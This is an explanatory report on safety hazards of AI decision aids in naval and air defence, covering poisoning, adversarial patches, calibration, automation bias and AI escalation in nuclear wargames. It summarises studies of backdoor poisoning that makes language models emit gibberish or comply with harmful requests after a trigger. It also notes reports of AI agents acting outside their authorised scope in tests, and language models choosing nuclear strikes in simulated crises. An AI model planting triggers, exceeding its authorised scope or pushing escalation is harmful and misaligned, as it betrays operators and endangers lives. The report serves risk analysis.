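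Language models can be poisoned with far less data, relative to their size. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. At every size, 250 planted documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, while 100 were not. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker needed a fixed percentage of the data, which would have made large models harder to poison. Gibberish is fairly harmless, but the team saw the same pattern when it planted examples in a later stage of training to make a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse.

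### Inputs crafted to deceive

An attacker who cannot tamper with the training data can still alter what the sensor records. The attacker uses a computer to search for a pattern that changes the model's output as much as possible, then prints it on a patch or works it into camouflage. The pattern may look like decoration to a person because the model relies on visual details that people ignore.

Patches of this kind can hide an object without disguising it as something else. In *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026), researchers designed printable patches for the hulls of uncrewed boats. With full access to the camera software, they made one detector miss 6 of 33 boats and another miss 8 of 35. Against a detector they had not used in the design, the miss rate was only 5–8%. Glare and spray raised the miss rate by as much as 22 points. No patch made a detector label a hostile boat as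 benign, but there were too few images to rule out rare successes.

Adversarial patches designed on a computer can still work when printed. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026), printed patches lowered a detector's confidence when researchers filmed real vehicles from the air. Patches beside the vehicle had worked best in digital tests, but patches on the vehicle generally worked best outdoors, so the attacks that rank highest in digital tests may not be the most effective in the field. In a digital test in *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), a person detector's average precision fell from 0.70 to 0.26 when researchers replaced random camouflage patterns with optimised ones in the same colours.

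### Confidence that does not match accuracy

The warship's aid might report that a swarm is "harmless, 95%". This number is useful only if it is calibrated, which means that among all the answers given with confidence *p*, a share *p* are correct:

P(correct | confidence = *p*) = *p*

If a decision aid is well calibrated, about five of every 100 swarms it labels harmless with 95% confidence will not be harmless. Training does not guarantee calibration. It rewards a model for raising the score of the correct label even after the model classifies an example correctly, which can make the model overconfident. Many classifiers must also divide 100% among a fixed set of labels, so they give a drone of an unknown type one of those labels, sometimes with high confidence.

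The weather experiment measures calibration only indirectly, because it does not compare the detector's stated confidence with its accuracy at each confidence level. On the hardest mixed set, only 16% of the objects that the clear-weather detector reported were correct. Ngu and colleagues then used simple learned rules, such as one that pedestrians and vehicles should not overlap, to discard suspect detections. This raised the share of correct detections to 54%, while the share of real objects found fell only from 14% to 13%. Most of the discarded detections were therefore errors that the detector had reported as real objects.

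### Invented statements from language models

Vendors advertise language models to armed forces for writing briefings and draft reports, according to Wood and colleagues. These models generate text piece by piece, choosing a likely continuation each time. A likely continuation is often true, but no built-in step checks the finished sentence against the facts. If contact reports usually name the vessel that launched a drone, a model drafting one for the destroyer might name a trawler that nobody saw, in a sentence that reads as smoothly as the accurate ones around it.

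How often this happens depends on the model, the subject and whether the model has reliable documents to work from. The rate on a general-knowledge quiz is a poor guide to the rate in contact reports, so a navy would have to check drafts against the ship's own sensor records. Developers also use language models to run agents, which are programs that carry out a series of actions. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported that agents had acted outside their authorised scope during tests.

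### Changed behaviour after an update

Retraining a model to improve it on one task can change its answers on another, because this may alter all its parameters at once and no separate group of them handles fishing drones or fog. With conventional software, programmers can see which lines a colleague changed and work out what depends on them.

One of Shaya's comparisons resembles an update, though he did not set out to study updates. He replaced his first network, which had learned from ordinary photographs before he trained it on radar, with a newer one that had learned from about 180,000 radar images. Both scored 99.1% on the standard test of military vehicles. With the vehicles blanked out, the newer network scored 79.2% and the first 73.3%, so the newer one was better at exploiting the background. On civilian vehicles in new scenes, the newer network scored 16.8% and the first 22.8%.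 A navy that checked only the standard test would have approved the replacement as harmless. An official benchmark had ranked the two networks in the opposite order on new scenes, which Shaya attributes to differences in training. Another risk, then, is that the same design can behave differently after a second round of training.

Adding training data can also make a network worse at recognising some objects. In another experiment, Shaya gave the network images from the test angle for most vehicle types but not for a few. With a 45-degree gap, accuracy on those few was 9.0%, compared with 22.4% when no type had images from that angle. The network misclassified most of their images as the types it had been trained on from the test angle. Similarly, if the Navy added fresh images of three drones to the aid's training data, the aid might become worse at recognising a fourth.

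If nobody updates a model, its error rate can rise as tactics, equipment and weather change.

### Where each hazard enters

In *AI Hazard Management*, Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2023) collected 24 "AI hazards" from the literature and assigned each to one or more stages of a system's life. They use "hazard" to mean a root cause, such as wrong labels, which would be a causal factor under MIL-STD-882E. They illustrated the list through about four hours of interviews about a power-grid project. The list does not include estimates of how often each hazard occurs. It is more useful for deciding when to look for a problem than for judging how serious the problem is.

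Problems often enter an AI system at one stage and are noticed at another. *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023) reproduces a Navy researcher's list that places overfitting, in which a model follows its training examples too closely, after deployment. Schnitzer and colleagues place it in the modelling stage. Both placements make sense, since overfitting arises in training and causes harm in use. The map below places each problem at the stage where it enters, because a developer can still prevent it easily there.

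| Stage | What enters | Example on the warship | When it may come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Wrong labels, poisoned examples, missing conditions, misleading backgrounds | No swarm in the collection attacked | In testing, if the test data differ enough; otherwise at sea |
| Training | Reliance on the wrong cue, weakness to crafted patterns, poor calibration, invented statements | The aid recognises desert and not the drone | When the scenery changes or an enemy finds the weakness |
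| Testing | False reassurance | Test images are near-copies of training images | After approval |
| Deployment | Unfamiliar inputs, plus most of the ten common hazards | The ship sails into fog or loses power | Immediately for a power cut, perhaps never for a wrong label |
| Update | New errors in tasks that used to work, newly poisoned data | Better recognition of three drones spoils recognition of a fourth | At the next full test, if there is one |

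A poor test can miss faults introduced earlier. For example, the standard test for the newer radar dataset splits the images at random into training and test sets. Shaya notes that images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are almost identical. Near-copies can therefore end up in both sets, and a network can score well by memorising them.

### What newer models have changed

Developers can now reduce the danger of random labelling errors by using training methods that tolerate them, though these methods can fail when the errors follow a pattern. Using a larger or newer model does not automatically provide the same protection.

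Poisoning has not become harder as language models have grown, at least up to the 13 billion parameters that Souly and colleagues tested. Their experiments do not show whether this holds for the many current models that are much larger. Liezenga and colleagues compared an older military vehicle detector design with a newer one, and neither was clearly safer. At 30% poisoning, the best attack succeeded 29% of the time against the older design and 39% against the newer. At 40%, the rates were 52% and 50%.

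Unfamiliar inputs and wrong cues also remain hazards. Shaya's radar-trained network was newer and more specialised than the one he compared it with, and it depended more on the background. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) likewise cites recent benchmarks in which models built for a particular field performed better under some kinds of shift than others. Crafted patterns still worked in the 2026 experiments. The attackers had designed their patches for other software, so the low miss rate against the unfamiliar boat detector is not evidence of progress. None of these experiments directly compares older and newer models on calibration or invented statements.

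Not every system has all of these hazards. For example, a radar classifier does not generate text, so it cannot fabricate a vessel in a written report. A model with fixed parameters will not change its answers between updates.

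## Hazards that depend on the mission

A decision aid can become more dangerous when the Navy gives it a different task, even if its answers never change. The task determines what the aid will encounter, how long the crew has to check its advice and how serious a mistake would be.

### One aid, two patrols

Suppose the warship's aid raises an alarm for 99% of hostile contacts and 1% of harmless ones, where a contact is any object the ship's sensors are tracking. The ship goes on two patrols, and the aid assesses 100,000 contacts on each. On the peacetime patrol 1 contact in 1,000 is hostile, while on the patrol in the war zone half are.

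| | Peacetime patrol | War zone |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile contacts | 100 | 50,000 |
| Harmless contacts | 99,900 | 50,000 |
| Correct alarms | 99 | 49,500 |
| False alarms | 999 | 500 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 9% | 99% |
| Hostile contacts missed | 1 | 500 |

Statisticians call the share of hostile contacts the base rate. If *h* is the base rate, the chance that an alarm is right is:

P(hostile | alarm) = 0.99*h* / (0.99*h* + 0.01(1 − *h*))

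When 1 contact in 100 is hostile, only half of the aid's alarms are right. A buyer who hears that the aid is "99% accurate" might expect 99 alarms in 100 to be right, but that is true only in the war zone, where hostile contacts are much more common.

The more pressing danger also changes, from false alarms in peacetime to missed threats in the war zone. In peacetime, a crew that fired at every alarm would destroy ten harmless craft for each hostile one. In the war zone, 1 in every 100 contacts that the aid classifies as harmless is hostile, compared with about 1 in 99,000 in peacetime. Developers can usually adjust how readily a classifier raises an alarm, but a setting that suits one patrol may be wrong for the other.

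The crew also has to consider how bad each error would be. If only expected losses mattered, firing on a peacetime alarm would make sense when missing a hostile contact was more than about ten times as bad as destroying a harmless one. In the war zone, firing would make sense unless destroying a harmless contact was at least 99 times as bad as missing a hostile one. Law and orders may forbid firing whatever the ratio.

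### Three air defence missions

Cruz and colleagues imagined battle management aids in three missions and listed how each defence could fail.

In the first mission, an intercontinental missile, probably with a nuclear warhead, is heading for the United States. Officers work out a response from their standing procedures while a decision aid in the command network calculates its own. The two recommendations differ, and the officers reject the aid's. Cruz and colleagues list 13 failure modes. Six concern the aid, which can choose the wrong countermeasure, misjudge where the countermeasure will strike, overlook a faulty subsystem, mishandle a misfire, advise too late, or fail to revise its advice as the missile flies. Five concern the officers and their preparation, including outdated procedures, limited training and slow decisions. The other two are the conflict between the recommendations and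 the delay while the officers resolve it.

The officers may be right to reject the advice, but even a correct decision is useless if they make it after the interceptors can no longer reach the missile.

The second mission is the warship's encounter with a small armed swarm, which the aid takes for harmless. Its nine failure modes mostly concern what the aid has learned:

- The underlying algorithms are faulty.
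- The data on enemy tactics are out of date.
- The data on enemy weapons are out of date.
- The aid relies on patterns that mean nothing.
- New data overwrite the training data, or the data are lost.
- Training data leak to the enemy.
- The aid gives the wrong priority to new observations over its original training data.
- The aid recommends an ineffective engagement.
- The aid responds too late.

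Because this aid keeps learning at sea, an enemy can also train it by sending small groups of surveillance drones until the aid treats them as normal. The enemy could then send armed drones in a group of the same size. This requires no access to the ship's computers.

The third mission is the defence of a forward airfield. Bombers launch cruise missiles from beyond the range of the base's own sensors. Other radars detect the threat, and a strategic-level aid directs the base to attack the bombers, but the local aid selects the cruise missiles as targets. Both choices are defensible, since the bombers might launch again but the missiles already in the air will arrive first.

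The seven failure modes here arise largely from the disagreement. The strategic aid may be unable to process a refusal, update its advice too late or assign the wrong forces. Local commanders may distrust it, choose the wrong forces themselves or fail to report what they decided. There may also be no adequate procedure for settling the dispute. Engineers could test each aid separately, approve both and still leave the base exposed.

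Cruz and colleagues sorted the failure modes by type, and some have more than one.

| Mission | Failure modes | Fault in operation | Error in the AI's programming | Problem between people and machine | Enemy attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence | 13 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Warship | 9 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Airfield | 7 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

These counts suggest that a better-trained model would help the warship far more than the airfield. But the zeros are partly due to the team choosing one main concern for each mission before it listed the failures: distrust for missile defence, training data for the warship and conflicting aids for the airfield. A real destroyer's crew could certainly misread a display, and a real enemy might well jam the airfield's communications.

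The five team members were master's students, though they included Missile Defense Agency staff and a Marine Corps pilot. Their decision aids were hypothetical, and they called the risks "unquantifiable" and rated them from experience. Their lists can help another team decide what to look for, but they don't show how often anything goes wrong.

### What changes between missions

**Civilians and friendly forces** make a wrong engagement more harmful. They also tend to lower the base rate of real threats, because most of the extra contacts are harmless. If the destroyer moves from the open sea to a strait full of ferries and fishing drones, a larger share of its alarms will be false, and each false alarm will be more dangerous.

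**Time to decide** limits how much checking a person can do. An officer who has ten seconds instead of ten minutes can't ask for another radar sweep and can only accept or reject the AI's advice. In *Strategic Risks of AI-Enabled Automation*, a theoretical article without data, Vuletić (2026) argues that speed turns human review into a check of whether people followed the procedure rather than whether the answer is right. Tong Zhao of Princeton University, whom Jacobs quotes in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, expects military planners to have stronger incentives to rely on AI when time is extremely short. People would then rely on AI most in the situations that leave little time to check it.

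**Lost communications** can leave an aid working from outdated information about the battle. At the airfield, a strategic aid that never receives the local commander's decision may keep assigning forces that are already busy. Wood and colleagues describe AI for "last mile targeting", which can guide a weapon after it loses contact with its operator. Jamming could therefore turn a supervised weapon into an unsupervised one without any change to its software, so engineers need to assess the weapon both with and without supervision.

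**Rules of engagement** are the orders that state when a force may fire. If the destroyer may fire only after an attack has begun, a false "hostile" label puts the crew on alert but should not lead to a launch. If it may fire at any drone labelled hostile within a certain distance, the same error can cause it to shoot down a fishing company's drone. A change in the rules can therefore make a previously acceptable error rate unacceptable.

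**An enemy who adapts** can change the error rate. Fog can also confuse a classifier, but an enemy can study the classifier's weaknesses and exploit them. The enemy in the warship scenario does this by using harmless drones to hide a later attack. Vuletić describes the opposite deception, in which an adversary slightly distorts the data entering a detection system to trigger a defensive reaction. The 99% and 1% in the patrol example might describe the aid's performance in trials, but an enemy who learned how the aid worked would try to make both figures worse.

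### Escalation between states

If a destroyer shoots down a foreign navy's surveillance drone because of a classification error, that navy may fire back. The risk of escalation, an increase in the scope or intensity of a conflict, depends heavily on the mission. On a test range, the same error would only destroy a drone. Escalation can also happen without an error, since a decision aid might correctly advise a commander to put forces on alert and the other side might mistake the alert for preparation to attack.

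Researchers have studied this hazard by placing language models in simulated crises. Their experiments concern government advice and decisions rather than systems like the warship's classifier. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but a model could still influence the options leaders see.

#### Nuclear crisis games

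In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides acted simultaneously, with options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

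Each model appeared 14 times, counting both sides of a game against itself. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for battlefield targets, in 86% of its appearances, Gemini in 79%, and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, although models sometimes reduced their level of violence. After a player used tactical nuclear weapons, the opponent de-escalated only 18% of the time.

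A deadline appeared to make one model much more likely to use nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its appearances in open-ended games and in all of those in games with a deadline. This comparison covers only 14 appearances, and Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. Even so, a team that tested such a model only in open-ended crises could have concluded that it was restrained.

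All-out nuclear war occurred three times in the simulated games, but a model deliberately chose it only once. The other two cases came from a rule that simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a player's action with a more aggressive one. Such accidents happened in 86% of games. Jacobs mistakenly describes them as choices that went beyond the models' own reasoning, when the simulation imposed them.

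#### Repeated questions about nuclear policy

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, used single questions instead of a continuing game. They wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied which country was making the decision. Eight models answered every version five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model had to recommend one of three options: no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force.

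Each model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of its escalation answers, and actual use in less than 2%. When the researchers repeated the escalation prompts, all five answers agreed for only 43% of them. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. An officer who asked once would not know that the next answer might be very different.

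The models' advice also varied with the country they were advising. On average, they recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers for North Korea and about 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because real countries have different nuclear policies and some of the variation may be appropriate. Still, testing a model's advice to one country is a poor guide to what it would advise another.

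GPT-5.2 took part in both studies and used nuclear weapons far more often in Payne's games. Part of the gap arises because a game gives a player many chances to act. Payne's games lasted roughly 16 turns on average. Over 16 turns, a model with a 2% chance of nuclear use on each turn would use nuclear weapons at least once in about 28% of games, which is still well below the observed 64%. The difference in tasks probably explains much of the rest, since Payne's players were trying to defeat an opponent that fought back, while the models in the benchmark answered isolated questions.

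#### Can better instructions prevent escalation?

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) argues that calls to restrict these models are premature because simple changes can make them less aggressive. The paper adapts a wargame by Rivera and colleagues, who had found that all five models they tested were prone to sudden escalation. In the game, one model plays eight nations for 14 simulated days, and each action is scored from −2 for a peaceful step to 60 for nuclear escalation.

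Elbaum and Panter used Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Its average escalation score was 6.37 with the original instructions. Asking it to think about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57%, to 2.76. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the output is, from 1 to 0.01 cut the score by 48%. Adding a short summary of research on escalation cut it by only 8%.

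The experiment included only ten runs of each version, all with one model. The game also did not measure whether the nations achieved their aims, so a nation that gave up everything it was supposed to defend could score well. Some escalation remained even with the de-escalation prompt. The average score on the last day was 6.5 with the prompt and 11.1 without it. The experiment shows that wording can make a large difference, but not that the same wording would restrain another model facing a deadline.

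#### How realistic are the games?

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object that these games provide data about language models, not the people who fight wars. This is a serious objection for a planner who wants to predict a foreign leader's behaviour, but it matters less to a safety engineer, who needs to know what the software will advise. However, neither Payne's games nor the other two experiments included a person who could reject the advice, so they cannot show how often bad advice would lead to a bad decision.

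They also lack a human baseline, which makes it hard to judge whether the models were unusually aggressive. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier US–China wargame, without nuclear options, in which models could respond more aggressively than national-security experts. Making models more human-like might not solve the problem. *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* (Cohen, 2026) argues that even a model that mirrored human decision-making would not capture how strange people can be.

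Another objection is that a model's text can determine both what a player attempts in an open-ended wargame and what then happens in the simulation (Matlin, 2026, *Position*). A model acting as referee could therefore escalate a crisis even if the players had not escalated it. The game that Elbaum and Panter used is somewhat exposed to this problem, because a language model wrote the daily update on the state of the world. Matlin would use such games to stress-test models, but would not let them inform military planning without a safety case that others could audit.

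The cause of the escalation is also still unknown, as League and Dawson (2026) argue in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, for which they ran their own game between two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. Developers may have to change the model if the behaviour comes from the training text, but if it comes from the rules of the game, changing the model could fix a problem that does not exist outside the simulation.

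The experiments are good evidence that a model's advice can change with its role, its instructions and the country it advises, but a navy cannot use them to estimate how likely a real decision aid is to start a war.

#### Advice on whether to go to war

*Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) distinguishes AI used during a war from AI that informs the decision to start one. It notes that many existing frameworks, including the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, do not make this distinction.

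The difference matters because people can discover some errors and not others. If the warship's aid misses an armed swarm, the crew will probably find out when the drones attack. But if a government strikes first because an aid classified troop movements as preparation for an invasion, nobody can observe whether the invasion would have happened. As Müller and colleagues point out, such advice is nearly impossible to prove wrong. Engineers therefore cannot measure its error rate the way the patrol example assumes.

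### Does the division into general and mission-specific hazards hold?

The division saves work because once engineers have developed a reliable backup power supply or a safe way to install updates, they can use it on a supply truck as well as a destroyer and spend more time on problems such as armed swarms that look harmless. Cruz and colleagues traced many of the failures in their scenarios to poor-quality software or training data, and recommended similar remedies across the missions, including user training and regular updates.

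STPA gives a reason to doubt general lists of hazards, because it treats a command as unsafe only in a particular context. For example, "engage" is the right order against an armed swarm but would be wrong if the drones were a fishing company's. Vuletić draws on Leveson's related argument that safety depends on controlling the whole system, not only on the reliability of its parts. Taken strictly, this means that a general list contains only possible causes, which become hazards once someone specifies how the system will be used.

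The lists in Cruz and colleagues' study support this criticism. Outdated data is listed as a hazard common to all computer systems, and again in the warship scenario as outdated data on enemy tactics and weapons. Late advice is listed under all three missions, although any software can be slow. The team also identified a generic concern, that the aid's recommendation might be wrong or ineffective. Because it applied to all three scenarios, they examined it within each one rather than in a separate scenario.

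The division works better for causes and remedies than for hazards and risks, because a team can reuse what it knows about a cause but has to reconsider the danger whenever the mission changes.

| Cause | What the team can reuse | What the team must reassess |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated data | The process for checking and installing updates | How quickly the enemy changes tactics |
| Late advice | Measurements of processing time | How long the crew has before an attack |
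| False alarms | Measured error rates, if the inputs remain similar | The base rate and who is nearby |
| Power loss | The design of the backup supply | What the crew must do if the backup fails |

The team can apply this by asking whether it can write both a requirement and its pass mark without naming the mission. It can for "check every update before installing it", but not for "update the data often enough", because how often is enough depends on the mission. Cruz and colleagues suggest updating the warship's data on enemy tactics monthly or as needed. A month might be adequate in peacetime but far too long against an enemy who changes tactics every few days.

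The hazard tracking system can therefore hold one shared entry for a cause and its remedy, linked to a separate risk assessment for each mission. Without the separate assessments, staff might see that engineers have dealt with a "general" hazard and assume it needs no further attention. If the Navy moved the aid from the peacetime patrol to the war zone, the software would still miss 1% of hostile contacts, but the number it missed would rise from 1 to 500.

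## Trusting the machine too much or too little

The destroyer's decision aid will make some mistakes on any patrol, and the Navy relies on an officer to catch them. How much the officer helps depends on which advice they reject. A person and a machine that each work acceptably alone can do worse together.

Suppose every swarm is either armed or harmless. The aid labels 95% of swarms correctly, the officer would judge 90% correctly without it, and their errors are independent. Both are right about 85.5% of swarms, only the aid is right about 9.5%, and only the officer is right about 4.5%. When they disagree, the officer has to choose. If *r* is the chance that the officer follows the aid when it is right, and *w* is the chance that the officer follows it when it is wrong, then:

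P(correct decision) = 0.855 + 0.095*r* + 0.045(1 − *w*)

| What the officer does in a disagreement | *r* | *w* | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows good advice and rejects bad advice | 1 | 0 | 99.5% |
| Always follows the aid | 1 | 1 | 95.0% |
| Always overrules the aid | 0 | 0 | 90.0% |
| Rejects good advice and follows bad advice | 0 | 1 | 85.5% |

The last row is extreme, but the result falls below the officer's own 90% whenever *w* is more than about 2.1 times *r*. This could happen if an enemy designs decoys that fool the aid convincingly, while the aid's correct warnings look like glitches.

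The second row shows a more common worry. An officer who always agrees with the aid catches none of its errors, but a safety assessment may still count that officer as a second check. The assumption that the officer and the aid make errors independently is also optimistic, because fog can mislead both, and an officer who has come to rely on the aid may stop forming a separate judgement.

### Automation bias and disuse

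Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. When the aid labels the armed swarm harmless, it makes an error of omission more likely, because the officer sees no prompt to act.

Disuse, the opposite mistake, is rejecting or ignoring advice that deserves trust. Psychologists call it "algorithm aversion" when people prefer their own judgement despite evidence that an algorithm does better. Nobody can diagnose either mistake from a single decision, such as the officers' rejection of their aid's plan in the missile defence scenario.

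*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as an example of disuse. According to the paper, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The US Navy's inquiry supports the narrower claim that the system's data showed the aircraft climbing while the crew believed it was descending. In both accounts, the crew did not use correct information from the system.

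### An experiment in nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to study how people used advice in a simple military task. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's.

After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant had ten rounds with a time limit and partly hidden aircraft. Participants gave an answer, then usually received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether the adviser had finished "extensive testing and training" or was still undergoing it, and whether the advice was right. In one of the nine conditions, participants received no advice.

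Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. After AI advice, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as overconfidence among people who know a little about AI. People who had failed every practice round switched after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score.

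However, switching is an imperfect measure of automation bias, because someone who switches from a wrong answer to a right one has used the advice well. The curve shows that people with moderate knowledge relied on the AI more, but not that they relied on it too much. A supplementary analysis offers better evidence that background helps. Among people who had done badly during practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rather than introducing one rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased.

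### The West Point cadets

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They call the result the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. The main comparison uses only the easier rounds, in which participants could work out the right answer from the picture.

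| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice in the analysis | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of those rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of doing so when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch on correct AI advice, as a share of those rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians (95% confidence intervals 4.4–12.1% and 15.0–21.3%), and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Cadets also paid attention to what they heard about the adviser, switching in 8.5% of rounds when it had finished its testing and in 4.6% when it had not. The comparable civilians switched about equally often in both cases.

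The last row of the table is much harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues treat it as algorithm aversion and conclude that both groups were more likely to discount good advice than to accept bad advice. They describe the rounds in this analysis as ones in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but there appear to be too many rounds for that. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions provided AI advice, so cadets would have received AI advice of any kind in about 524 easier rounds. The analysis includes 516. It therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who was already right and kept the answer would then count as having rejected correct advice, so the true rate of disuse could be far below 44%.

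The estimates of automation bias have the same problem, because participants who were already wrong could not switch to the wrong answer. Among those who actually faced a contradiction, the rate was probably higher than 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

It is also unclear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues think military and AI training helped but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The cadets were better at identifying the aircraft and knew more about AI, and the statistical model adjusts for both. It cannot adjust for the date, since all the civilians answered in 2022 and all the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. The cadets were also volunteers, 236 of the 529 the course director had contacted.

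### From test subjects to crews

Horowitz and Kahn argued that the general public would do this task much as low-ranking military personnel would. The West Point results count against that assumption, because civilians followed wrong advice about twice as often as the cadets did. But cadets are not a trained crew either, and conditions on a ship differ from those in the experiments, which could change the error rate.

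The most important difference between these experiments and real use is the aid's past reliability. By design, the advice in the experiments was right only about half the time, and participants received feedback only during practice. A decision aid at sea might be right for months. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A year of correct labels could make the destroyer's officer less likely to check the one that is wrong, an effect that a ten-round survey cannot reproduce. Improving an aid may therefore reduce the number of errors but make people less likely to catch those that remain.

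Time pressure and workload also affect how much people rely on advice. In the nine-country experiment, people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch their answer after AI advice in the harder rounds. Those rounds changed both the time limit and how much of the aircraft was visible, so the effect of time alone is unknown. Relying more on advice may also be sensible when less of the aircraft is visible. Participants had no other tasks, whereas an officer on watch also has to listen to the radio and follow other contacts, which leaves less attention for checking the advice. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns commanders that stress can affect how such biases influence their use of decision aids.

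Neither experiment varied rank. A lieutenant might hesitate to question a label that the captain has already accepted, and might have no choice if standing orders require following the aid. Kahn and colleagues point out that the second case would be a failure of the senior officers who wrote the orders, and the lieutenant might not be biased.

Participants in the experiments had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice, which is unusually favourable to independent thought. The destroyer's officer, by contrast, sees the aid's label from the start. Participants could also change their answers only after receiving advice, so the experiments could not measure omissions and are little guide to how an officer would respond if the aid missed a swarm.

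Some of the general findings probably carry over, such as the influence of skill and of what people know about an adviser's testing, but the percentages do not. If an engineer used 8.3% in the destroyer's fault tree as the chance that the officer accepts a wrong label, that figure would come from students who looked at pictures for a few seconds with nothing at stake.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

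Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks and classifies aircraft and missiles and can fire automatically or with a crew's approval. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn describe these accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid, in an organisation that routinely defaulted to the automated settings.

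The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. The Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the crew fired, believing they were acting in self-defence. The British Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident summary shows that several checks could have saved the Tornado.

| Check | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| Electronic identification | The Tornado did not answer the battery's signal, most likely because its equipment had lost power |
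| Classification rules | The criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world and nobody had narrowed them to the threat from Iraq |
| Contact with headquarters | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the airspace |
| The crew's judgement | The crew had about a minute to decide, and its training had concentrated on general threats and not on recognising false alarms |

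According to the same inquiry, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. But waiting could have killed the crew if the missile had been real.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 after the system mistook it for a ballistic missile. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on Patriot's performance in the war. It found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. This suited a defence against heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles. False alarms were therefore the more pressing danger, as they had been on the destroyer's peacetime patrol. The board wanted operators to have more control.

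Automation bias only partly explains these deaths. The crew that shot down the Tornado trusted a wrong classification, but they had no identification signal and little contact with headquarters, so they had almost nothing to check it against. A more sceptical crew with the same information might still have fired.

### The Chinese ship in 2026

A late check seems to have prevented a more recent accident, although the evidence comes entirely from anonymous sources. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (CNN, 18 September) that an intelligence report claiming a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran.

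An analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, and the chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear-related. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, which retells the CNN story, the analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, which military officials treated like any other. Shortly before the planned operation, officials examined the report more closely, discovered that AI had helped produce it, and called off the boarding.

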